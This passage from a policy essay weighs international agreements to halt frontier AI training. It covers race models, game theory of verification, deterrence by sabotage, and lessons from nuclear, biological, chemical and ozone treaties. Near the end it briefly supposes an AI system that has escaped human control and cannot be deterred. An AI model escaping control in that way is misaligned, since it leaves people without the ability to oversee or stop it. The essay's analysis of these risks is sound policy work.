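The threat also assumes that American companies want to sell everywhere. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that American developers and officials have their own reasons to limit foreign sales: fear that rivals will copy models by training on their outputs, fear of misuse, and a possible shortage of computing power. In June 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic said it would extend access to its Mythos model to fifteen partner countries, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreigners. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order, Brookings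 reports. Customers who fear losing access in this way are in a poor position to threaten a boycott.

Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* calls pursuing such leverage unrealistic and would prefer that safety advocates in these countries work on how their own societies use AI. An unnamed policy adviser quoted in BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* said that if Canada's prime minister called for a pause, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacks the chips to make such a statement count. The adviser therefore wanted a coalition.

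Leicht's criticism applies better to Canada than to the Netherlands or Taiwan. Forethought has discussed a deal in which allies keep supplying chips and the United States keeps giving them its best AI. The allies might also demand kill switches on American data centres, in case Washington stopped sharing its AI once it no longer needed their help. Forethought concedes that this is far outside what politicians would now consider.

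Middle powers could also help check compliance. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, which offers about $10 million for work on the subject, lists neutral verification among their possible roles. A neutral country could host the data centre used to test each side's records, so neither the United States nor China would have to trust one in the other's territory.

### How a race makes developers careless

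A small agreement is worth having partly because it would leave fewer competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the effect of having fewer competitors. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

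A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best given what the others do.

If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the result for *n* teams is:

safety = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

Doubling the number of teams halves the precautions they take once safety is below its maximum. If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity between teams, *e*. With a lead of 0.4, the winner takes a 60% risk of disaster at full enmity (*e* = 1) and a 20% risk at half that enmity.

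The table uses the paper's formulas with μ = 2, which means the gap between the most and least capable possible teams counts for twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
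| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

When everyone's capability is known, going from five teams to two cuts the risk from 67% to 42%. Halving the enmity between the two teams lowers it to 23%. But Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams lower the risk when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and therefore reckless team is then less likely to win.

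Their most surprising result is that information makes the race more dangerous. This is a problem for an agreement that relies on inspection, because inspectors would show each government how close its rival was. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies the result with a later model, in which teams compete less if they discover a wide gap and cut corners if they discover a narrow one. American and Chinese companies were only months apart in 2026, which suggests that the gap is narrow enough to be dangerous and that inspections without limits on training could do harm.

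*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human participants who fell behind developed AI less safely. If governments behave similarly, the countries that an agreement leaves behind are the most likely to take risks, which is a reason to offer them something for joining.

The Armstrong model can't show whether an agreement would hold, because it assumes that somebody always builds the AI and that nobody can choose to stop. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models how fast companies choose to go. Its illustrative scenario has three frontier companies and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. In every case it reports, removing the contest between the companies closes most of the gap between racing and coordinating. This supports limits that bind all the leading companies, rather than only asking each one to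 be careful.

### When holding back becomes the better choice

Suppose the United States and China each get 6 units of benefit if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 2. Information alone can't change this outcome, but verification could, because it lets the parties stop a violator.

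Now suppose inspectors have a chance *d* of catching a lone violator in time. If they do, the other side and its partners stop the project, which leaves the violator with a payoff of 1 and the country that obeyed with 5. The table shows the American payoff first and the Chinese second. The numbers are illustrative.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| No verification: US holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
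| No verification: US races | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Half of violations caught: US holds back | 6, 6 | 2.5, 4.5 |
| Half of violations caught: US races | 4.5, 2.5 | 2, 2 |

If half of violations are caught, each country does better by holding back, whatever the other does. If a share *d* of violations is caught, a lone violator can expect 8 − 7*d*, which is less than the 6 it would get from mutual restraint when *d* is above about 29%. Between 29% and 40%, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, as in Carlsmith's stag hunt. Above 40%, a country does better by obeying even if it expects its rival to cheat.

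With these numbers, modest inspections would be enough, and Choussat and Khoja think inspectors inside companies would do far better. But the detection rate needed depends on how much leaders think they could win or lose. If racing alone were worth 30 instead of 8, inspectors would have to catch 83% of violations. An essay in Lawfare describes competitors who believe that the winner will rule the world and that coming second could mean annihilation. If being beaten were worth −20 instead of 0, a government that expected its rival to cheat would hold back only if the chance of detection were at least 88%.

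Fear of losing control of AI has the opposite effect, because it makes winning look less attractive. In Carlsmith's example, this fear is strong enough to make mutual restraint stable without any inspection. The two governments' beliefs about AI may therefore matter as much as their ability to monitor each other.

The penalty for violating an agreement could be commercial rather than military. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu and colleagues modelled developers who choose in each round whether to follow safety precautions. In the model, developers caught neglecting precautions get no benefit because customers won't adopt their products. Middle powers too weak to impose a halt could supply part of this penalty by refusing to buy from a violator.

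### What would remain of the war risk

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain how a race could lead to war. Each side might fear that the other would soon be able to find its submarines, shoot down its missiles or invent new weapons. Even if the fear were mistaken, it could make both quicker to strike in a crisis. A race would also raise the stakes in the dispute over Taiwan, which makes many of the advanced chips.

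A working halt would help most with the fear of being overtaken, since neither side could expect a sudden leap by the other. It would do much less to limit military use of the models that armies already have. Automated warfare shortens the time for decisions even if nobody trains a better model. States could let existing AI help decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues note that the Soviet "dead hand" system already partly automated such decisions. They think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Some governments have given assurances against automating launch decisions, but a training cap wouldn't hold them to these, so the issue needs its own agreement.

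Existing AI also makes it harder to judge a rival's strength. Officials can't count what a model might do the way they can count missiles, and a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. Two countries could then go to war, each believing it would win. A chip register and a shared ceiling on training would reduce this uncertainty, though they wouldn't show how well each army used its models.

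The agreement itself could cause a war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either power would now attack the other's data centres, because both have nuclear weapons, leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a data centre seems harmless. But they think leaders might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival were visibly about to gain a decisive advantage.

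Under a treaty, a large training run would no longer look harmless, because both governments would have declared such runs dangerous and promised to stop them. The threat to attack would be more believable, so fewer states would cheat. But a government that did cheat, or seemed to, would face a more determined opponent.

False alarms could add up over a long halt. If inspectors monitored 1,000 sites, and each site had a 0.1% chance per year of raising a false alarm that survived the first checks, the parties would face about one wrongful accusation a year. Most would end in an inspection, but an accusation made during a crisis over another issue would be dangerous, because the accused government might refuse inspectors for reasons unrelated to AI.

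### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists think the great powers could restrain each other without an agreement. If a rival came close to a dangerous advance, a state would sabotage its project, and because every state would expect this, none would push too far ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Barnett and Scher's Threat of Sabotage scenario is similar.

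Two hostile governments could begin this approach immediately, without signing an agreement. It also works against weaker countries that refuse to join one. Its supporters can fairly point out that a treaty would ultimately rely on the same threat, since MIRI's draft treaty allows members to attack a violator's hardware.

Barnett and Scher mainly worry that the arrangement is stable only while each side can see and disrupt the other's projects. A laboratory would have to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but not a rival state. Companies and governments have strong reasons to improve their security, so this balance might not last. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop a determined AI project. If cyberattacks couldn't, the remaining threat would be a strike on a nuclear power's territory.

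Suppose a government is deciding whether to carry out its threat to sabotage a rival. It values stopping the rival at 5, letting the rival win at 0, and a war at −50. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if the chance of it starting a war is below about 9%. If the government instead values the rival's victory at −40, nearly as bad as war, sabotage is worthwhile as long as that chance is below about 82%. So the threat is either hard to believe or very dangerous, depending on how much the two sides fear losing.

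Deterrence through sabotage also lacks an agreed limit. A treaty can set one, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, so each government knows what would provoke a response and can ask for an explanation before responding. Without an agreed limit, each side has to guess what the other will tolerate, and a company might exceed that without knowing it. Deterrence would slow both countries, but it would give them no way to confirm that a project had stopped and little reason to share safety research.

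Barnett and Scher also suggest that credible promises of non-aggression or a share of AI's benefits might turn mutual sabotage into a verified agreement. The time for this may be limited. Sabotage is feasible now because frontier training needs large, visible sites. If better methods made a few hundred chips enough, a rival would no longer know which sites to attack. Treaty members would also struggle to find such small sites, but they could at least try to slow the research that makes them possible.

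## Nuclear weapons control as a precedent

After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union had to choose between threats and an agreed limit on nuclear weapons. Many proposals for AI borrow from what they did, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own every dangerous part of the atomic industry, but the plan failed within months. In 1968 governments agreed on a narrower treaty, still in force, that let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons and asked all other countries not to build any.

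### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the UN General Assembly set up a commission to propose controls on atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how an American committee advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer decided that inspections alone would not be enough. Its report proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every activity with a military use. Countries could still operate power stations, using fuel that the Authority had treated to make it useless for bombs. No such treatment exists, though people believed at the time that it did. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

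Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the commission, presented a harsher version in June. His plan left mining and refining to private companies, removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters, and promised violators "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan that began with American disarmament. The table compares both plans with MIRI's draft treaty on AI.

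| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan | MIRI's draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of Soviet atomic resources; the United States gives up its bombs last | Everyone destroys atomic weapons within three months | Every country registers its large chip clusters within 120 days |
| Who checks | The Authority, which also runs the dangerous plants | A committee under the Security Council | A technical agency, plus national intelligence |
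| Veto | None on atomic matters | Permanent members of the Security Council keep theirs | The United States and China each have one |
| Punishment | Swift, and possibly military | Each country's own laws | Sanctions, then sabotage or attacks on AI hardware |

In December 1946 ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

The order of the plan's steps was a serious obstacle. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, compared the plan to a card game in which the Soviet Union had to show its only two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium supplies, before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Inspectors might also have found the sites that American bombers would need to hit. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection could have been thorough enough to reassure the United States without the Soviet Union seeing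 it as a threat to its survival.

Neither government wanted an agreement very much. Stalin had already committed himself to building a bomb. Many American officials wanted to keep theirs because their shrunken army could not defend Europe. They expected the monopoly to last many years, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. By mid-1946 both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda, and Zaidi and Dafoe think that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. They warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

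They also suggest that a deal might have been easier to reach if the two countries had been about equally strong. This is encouraging for AI, since American and Chinese companies were only months apart in 2026 and both governments could register their chips at the same time. But a chip register is also a list of targets, so China could come to fear inspection as the Soviet Union did.

Critics of Baruch, including the senior diplomat Dean Acheson, thought the veto he focused on hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the agreement, the others could act without the UN's permission. The same is true of punishment under MIRI's draft. The draft's veto on challenge inspections matters much more, because a government that can refuse inspectors can hide the evidence others would need before acting.

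Some Americans wanted to impose the Baruch Plan by force. In 1949 George Eliot, a military analyst, called for the United States to threaten to drop atomic bombs on Soviet nuclear sites unless the Soviet Union accepted the plan. The American government never did this, but Eliot's proposal shows that a plan meant to prevent war can lead people to threaten war to impose it.

### The bargain of 1968

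The UN dissolved its atomic commission in 1952. In 1957 governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities but does not own them. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted controls may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. The nuclear record supports this, but partial controls can leave out part of the problem. According to Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 5 Part 1* (2021), the early plans treated the growth of existing arsenals and the spread of weapons to new countries as closely related problems, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 dealt mainly with the spread.

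Under the NPT, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections, and in return gained access to peaceful nuclear technology.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the inspections, called safeguards. A country declares its nuclear material and where it keeps it. Inspectors then count containers, measure samples and install cameras. They visit often enough to notice a theft before anyone could turn the material into a bomb, which means every month for the most dangerous kinds and once a year for the least. For the most sensitive material, they aim for at least a 90% chance of noticing if a bomb's worth is missing. The IAEA sets that amount at 8 kilograms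 for plutonium, though critics say a bomb could need much less. Safeguards cost about $150 million in 2022.

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five might have them in the 1970s. That would have meant 11 to 21 new nuclear powers, but there have been six. China tested a bomb before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, and Israel, India and Pakistan never joined it. South Africa built a few bombs outside the treaty, dismantled them and joined in 1991. North Korea joined, left and then tested a bomb. Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban at the time, so his figure was more a warning than a careful forecast, but the gap is still large.

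### The countries that cheated or left

No country has acquired a nuclear weapon while a member of the NPT, but Baker cites a count of seven members that tried: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. None of them diverted a significant quantity of material from a facility under safeguards. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria instead built secret facilities that inspectors did not notice.

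Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon in the early 1990s. The IAEA then negotiated the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit many more places at 24 hours' notice. More than half of the members without nuclear weapons have accepted it. But the agency still depends on tips from national intelligence services to find undeclared sites. An AI treaty would probably also be weakest at detecting what countries don't declare, in this case chips.

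The first IAEA inspections in North Korea showed that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted, but years of diplomacy failed to stop its weapons program. North Korea withdrew from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated its arsenal at about 60 warheads in January 2026. The NPT sets no penalties for violations. The IAEA can report a violator to the UN Security Council, and member states then decide what to do.

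Iran shows what can happen when states use force to stop a nuclear program. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again in February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since the first attack. The inspectors therefore cannot account for some 440 kilograms of uranium close to weapons grade, enough for as many as ten bombs. They had been due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant on the day the bombing began, and the IAEA says it still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. Iran refuses to discuss new inspections while the American president threatens further attacks. Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026) reports growing calls to reconsider membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

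The bombing ruined much of Iran's nuclear programme, but it also ended the inspections from which other countries learned what remained. The Protective Actions in MIRI's draft could also end inspections, because a country whose data centres had just been bombed would have little reason to let inspectors count its surviving chips.

### How rivals came to accept inspectors

Treaties limiting American and Soviet missiles are the best evidence that hostile powers can accept intrusive checks. The first, in 1972, included no inspections because the Soviet Union feared espionage, so each side relied on satellites. In 1987 the two countries banned intermediate-range missiles and allowed each other's inspectors into their missile bases. The START treaty of 1991 extended inspections to long-range weapons, and New START continued them from 2011.

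Each side told the other where its launchers were and kept the list up to date. Inspectors visited declared sites 10 to 28 times a year, depending on the treaty, and mostly counted and measured things. The hosts could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning how they worked. Baker finds only one allegation of serious secret cheating under the three treaties with inspections. The United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 26 years after that treaty took effect, and later withdrew from it.

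Baker, who wrote the report as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, is cautiously optimistic. He thinks preparation could make checks on large-scale AI training about as manageable as nuclear checks. Engineers would need affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. Governments would need to set up a limited system early and strengthen it later, which is how all the strongest nuclear systems developed.

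But START had an advantage that an AI treaty would lack. Each side kept enough warheads to destroy the other, so a few dozen hidden ones would have changed little. A single hidden training run might matter a great deal if it produced a much more capable model. START I let either side suspend almost all the checks if it dispersed its forces in a crisis, when false suspicions are most dangerous. Russia stopped the New START inspections in 2022, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*.

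### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Many critics think nuclear technology and AI are too different for the comparison to help. Hatz replies that the differences are useful because they show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that atomic energy depends on specific materials found only in some parts of the world, and that international organisations often deal badly with private companies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, whereas nobody has a comparable way to detect harm from an AI system before it happens. This is a strong objection to a treaty on how AI may behave, but a weaker one to a cap on training, since inspectors can count chips.

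The table rates AI against nuclear weapons. "Harder" means that the feature makes states less likely to reach or keep an agreement on AI.

| Feature | AI is | Reason | Where experts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Easier now, harder later | Few firms can make advanced chips, but better methods keep lowering the number a violator needs. | *Silicon Sovereigns* stresses how specific nuclear materials are; Baker finds the chip supply more concentrated. |
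| Visibility of facilities | Harder | Small data centres look like ordinary buildings, and training leaves no trace like the particles from uranium enrichment. | Choussat and Khoja expect sales records to expose hidden sites; *How to Catch a GPU* is less confident about small ones. |
| Ease of copying | Harder | A thief with a model's weights can run it on a few chips, but a thief with a bomb design still needs the uranium or plutonium. | Delangue and Papadatos dispute whether open copies help defenders more than attackers. |
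| Civilian value | Harder | AI already earns money across the economy, whereas nuclear power was unproven in 1946. | Scher and colleagues think existing models would preserve much of the benefit; Amodei thinks a pause would give up too much. |
| Private ownership | Harder | Companies build frontier AI and can lobby against limits, while governments built the first bombs. | *Silicon Sovereigns* doubts that international bodies suit private firms; Baker notes that safeguards already cover commercial nuclear plants. |
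| Demonstrated catastrophe | Harder | Everyone had seen Hiroshima, but no AI disaster has come close. | Harris expects governments to wait for a disaster; MIRI thinks a change in public opinion could be enough. |
| Stable stopping point | Harder | Extra warheads add little once a country can survive an attack and retaliate, but more capable AI may go on adding power. | Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could create a stopping point. |
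| Breakout time | Harder | The largest data centres could exceed the draft treaty's cap within hours, so monthly visits would be useless. | Scher and colleagues would keep the chips under watch; supporters of a hardwired pause would retire them. |
| Secrets exposed by inspection | Harder | Hosts can cover a warhead while inspectors count it, but methods for checking AI without revealing code or weights are immature. | Choussat and Khoja would accept the exposure; Harack and colleagues would develop better tools first. |

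Some features matter much more than others, so counting the rows would be misleading. The most important is probably the stopping point. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limits partly because they had reached a level where neither gained much from more weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious level like that for AI.

One big difference that the table doesn't list favours agreement on AI. A country that builds a bomb controls it, whereas leaders who fear losing control of superintelligence have less reason to want to win the race to build it. But in 1946 leaders had far better evidence of the danger of nuclear weapons than anyone has about superintelligence, and they still failed to agree.

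### Slow progress and surviving arsenals

Governments usually tightened nuclear controls after something had frightened them.

| Year | Event | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Negotiated over the Baruch Plan and failed |
| 1962 | Cuban missile crisis | Banned most nuclear tests in 1963 and agreed on the NPT in 1968 |
| 1974 | India's first test | Exporting countries coordinated limits on nuclear sales |
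| 1991 | Discovery of Iraq's secret programme | Wrote the Additional Protocol, finished in 1997 |

The dates alone don't prove that the crises caused the agreements, though Baker finds a direct connection in Iraq's case. Either way, the slow pace is worrying for AI. After the Baruch Plan, governments took 22 years to reach the NPT and 41 to get inspectors into rival missile bases. A cap on AI training might become very hard to enforce in half that time.

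The nuclear powers never gave up their weapons. After they signed the NPT, the world's arsenals kept growing, to about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. They shrank greatly as the Cold War ended, and SIPRI counted 12,187 in January 2026, including retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. But the number in military stockpiles rose from 9,614 to 9,745 in a year. SIPRI (2026) warns that states are relying more on nuclear weapons, which reverses decades of effort to reduce their numbers and role.

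The conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) every few years ended without agreement in 2015, 2022 and 2026. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* attributes the latest failure to a dispute over Iran. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, thinks support for the treaty remains strong in words but weak in practice.

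An AI treaty like the NPT would let the United States and China keep building better models while preventing everyone else from doing so. It could reduce misuse by other states and terrorists, but it would do almost nothing about a race between the two leaders, or about either of them losing control of what it built. The halt that MIRI proposes would require the leaders to stop as well, which no nuclear treaty has achieved.

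### Whether luck or deterrence explains the record

Sceptics can argue that the NPT gets credit for restraint it did not cause. Most of its members never wanted the bomb, and many American allies felt safe under American protection. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes in the 1970s, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. The treaty's strong record among its members also partly reflects who joined, because several countries determined to have the bomb stayed out. An AI treaty could have a similar record and still fail if the most dangerous developer refused to sign.

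The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not work alone, but that doesn't mean it was useless. Inspections let neighbouring countries see that they were not in an arms race, and gave allies a reason to press a country that was hiding something. Nobody can say how many more countries would have built nuclear weapons without the treaty.

Luck is a bigger part of why there has been no nuclear war. If the chance of one had been 1% in every year since 1949, when a second country got nuclear weapons, the world would still have had a 46% chance of avoiding one for the 77 years to 2026. At 2% a year, the chance would have been 21%. The absence of war is therefore weak evidence that the risk was low, and an AI agreement that lasted a few decades without disaster might also have been lucky.

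Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons still made the world less dependent on luck. Nine nuclear powers make 36 pairs that could fight each other, and twenty-five would make 300. The risk would have grown less than eightfold, because most of those pairs would be friendly or far apart, but there would have been more crises and more chances for a false alarm.

Deterrence is the harder objection to applying this history to AI. Hatz reports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean. If they are right, the treaty depended on a mutual vulnerability that doesn't yet exist for AI.

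Even if such a balance came about, it would protect against only some of the dangers. The threat of retaliation can deter a government from attacking, but it can't prevent a laboratory from making a mistake. It might also fail to deter an AI system that had escaped human control, if the system had nothing its opponents could threaten.

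## Biological weapons, ozone and the record of other treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, agreed four years after the NPT, forbids every member to develop, make or keep germs and toxins as weapons, with no exception for the leading powers. The Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale, almost from the start. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The protocol ended nearly all the production it covers.

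### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it. The weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and they were cheap enough for poor countries to copy. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. Its members may still grow dangerous germs for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines, so whether a laboratory is breaking the rules can depend on what its owners intend.

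The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

In 1973 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made medicines and vaccines. The secret programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, whose work included antibiotic-resistant plague and anthrax. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. Researchers proved the true cause only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when they mapped where the victims had been and found most of them in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

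Western governments first got a clear account of the programme in 1989, when a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. Thousands of people had known about it for about fifteen years. This is discouraging for an AI agreement that relies on whistleblowers, especially if the violator is a state that can punish them and their families.

Without inspections, the Soviets also could not confirm that the Americans were complying. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later said he had believed that the United States was running a secret programme too. He changed his mind in 1991, when he visited the American sites and found them abandoned or converted to other work.

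Negotiators spent six years on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch determined cheaters and would expose the secrets of drug companies and American biodefence research. AI companies could make the same complaint about inspectors in their laboratories.

### How the ozone treaty worked

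Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. The original Montreal Protocol required members to halve their production and use of CFCs over about twelve years. In 1990 they agreed to stop completely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for richer countries. Members kept adding chemicals until the protocol covered nearly a hundred. Every country has joined.

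The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists four innovations in the protocol: money for poorer members, a formal role for scientific and economic evidence, a procedure for tightening the limits, and a way of handling members that fall behind. It also calls the use of trade restrictions novel. These restrictions made it costly to stay outside the protocol. *Article 4*, the trade clause published by the UN Environment Programme, required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect. Members were also to ban imports of products containing them. Later versions of the clause extended the import ban to newly controlled chemicals.

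This kind of pressure grows with membership. Suppose a country saves 10 units of money by staying outside the treaty and continuing to use cheap CFCs, but loses 0.3 units in trade for each member that closes its market. It is better off outside when there are 20 members, because it loses only 6 units, but better off joining once there are 34, because staying out would then lose it 10.2.

Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply with the Montreal Protocol and, from 1990, a fund that pays the extra cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. China and India joined only after members had agreed to create the fund.

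*The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) notes that people often cite the Montreal Protocol as one of the clearest examples of business influence on environmental negotiations, with DuPont and ICI helping to shape their governments' positions. DuPont was the world's largest CFC producer, but CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales, and it expected to sell the substitutes.

The United States also had good reason to act whatever other countries did, so it was not in a stag hunt. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring the country benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at a cost of about $21 billion. If the United States had cut CFCs on its own, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion.

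Members of the ozone treaty did cheat. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries claimed to be making almost none. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. The ozone layer could tolerate several years of undetected production, but a halt on AI training might fail in weeks.

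### What the chemical weapons treaty adds

The biological and ozone treaties differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more useful comparison for the biological treaty because it also bans a class of weapons but, unlike the biological treaty, has inspectors. It took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, according to the notes to the draft AI treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website.

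Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors confirmed in 2023 that the United States had destroyed the last of them. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants. The treaty bars members from selling some chemicals to countries outside it, which gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a mixed record. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators later concluded that its air force had kept dropping sarin and chlorine. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent against a former spy in Salisbury. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

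| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Ozone | MIRI's draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | None | Inspectors | Reports, trade records and air samples | Inspectors and a chip register |
| Cost of staying out | None | Some chemicals are unavailable | Lost trade | Chips and equipment are unavailable |
| What the leading powers could use instead | Nuclear weapons | Conventional and nuclear weapons | Other chemicals, often from the same companies | Existing AI models |
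| Harm from one hidden violation | Possibly catastrophic | Usually local | Small | Possibly catastrophic |

Inspections probably explain much of the difference between the two weapons treaties. The weapons themselves may explain some of it, since a germ weapons plant can be smaller than a chemical one and look just like a vaccine factory.

The ozone treaty succeeded without inspectors of that kind, mainly because few members gained much by cheating. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* reports that some researchers call ozone a "benign" problem for the European Community, meaning its members wanted much the same thing, and cites this as an explanation for how quickly they met their targets. The label fits the later years better than the negotiations, when European producers resisted deep cuts.

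The economist Scott Barrett gives more credit to the Montreal Protocol's design. In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, he contrasts the protocol with the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, which relies on voluntary pledges. The protocol reduced free riding through hard limits that tightened over time and a ban on trade. The two explanations are compatible, since substitutes made the limits cheap to accept and the trade rules dealt with countries that still preferred to stay out.

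A halt on frontier AI could use chip exports as its trade measure, but the substitutes for frontier models are much weaker than those for CFCs. A refrigerator with a new coolant keeps food just as cold, whereas existing models would not do what a better model could. Leaders who thought a better model would bring a decisive advantage would also have far more to gain from cheating than any CFC producer did.

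### Restraint without a strong treaty

Scientists have held back from cloning people although no worldwide treaty forbids it. After the birth of Dolly the sheep, the UN tried to write such a treaty. Almost every government opposed cloning babies, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for research, and in 2005 the talks ended in a non-binding declaration. Dozens of countries passed their own bans, and nobody has shown that a cloned person exists.

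Cloning was also dangerous and hardly profitable. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 cloned embryos, and few people wanted a cloned child enough to accept such odds. So this success is weak evidence that people would give up something valuable.

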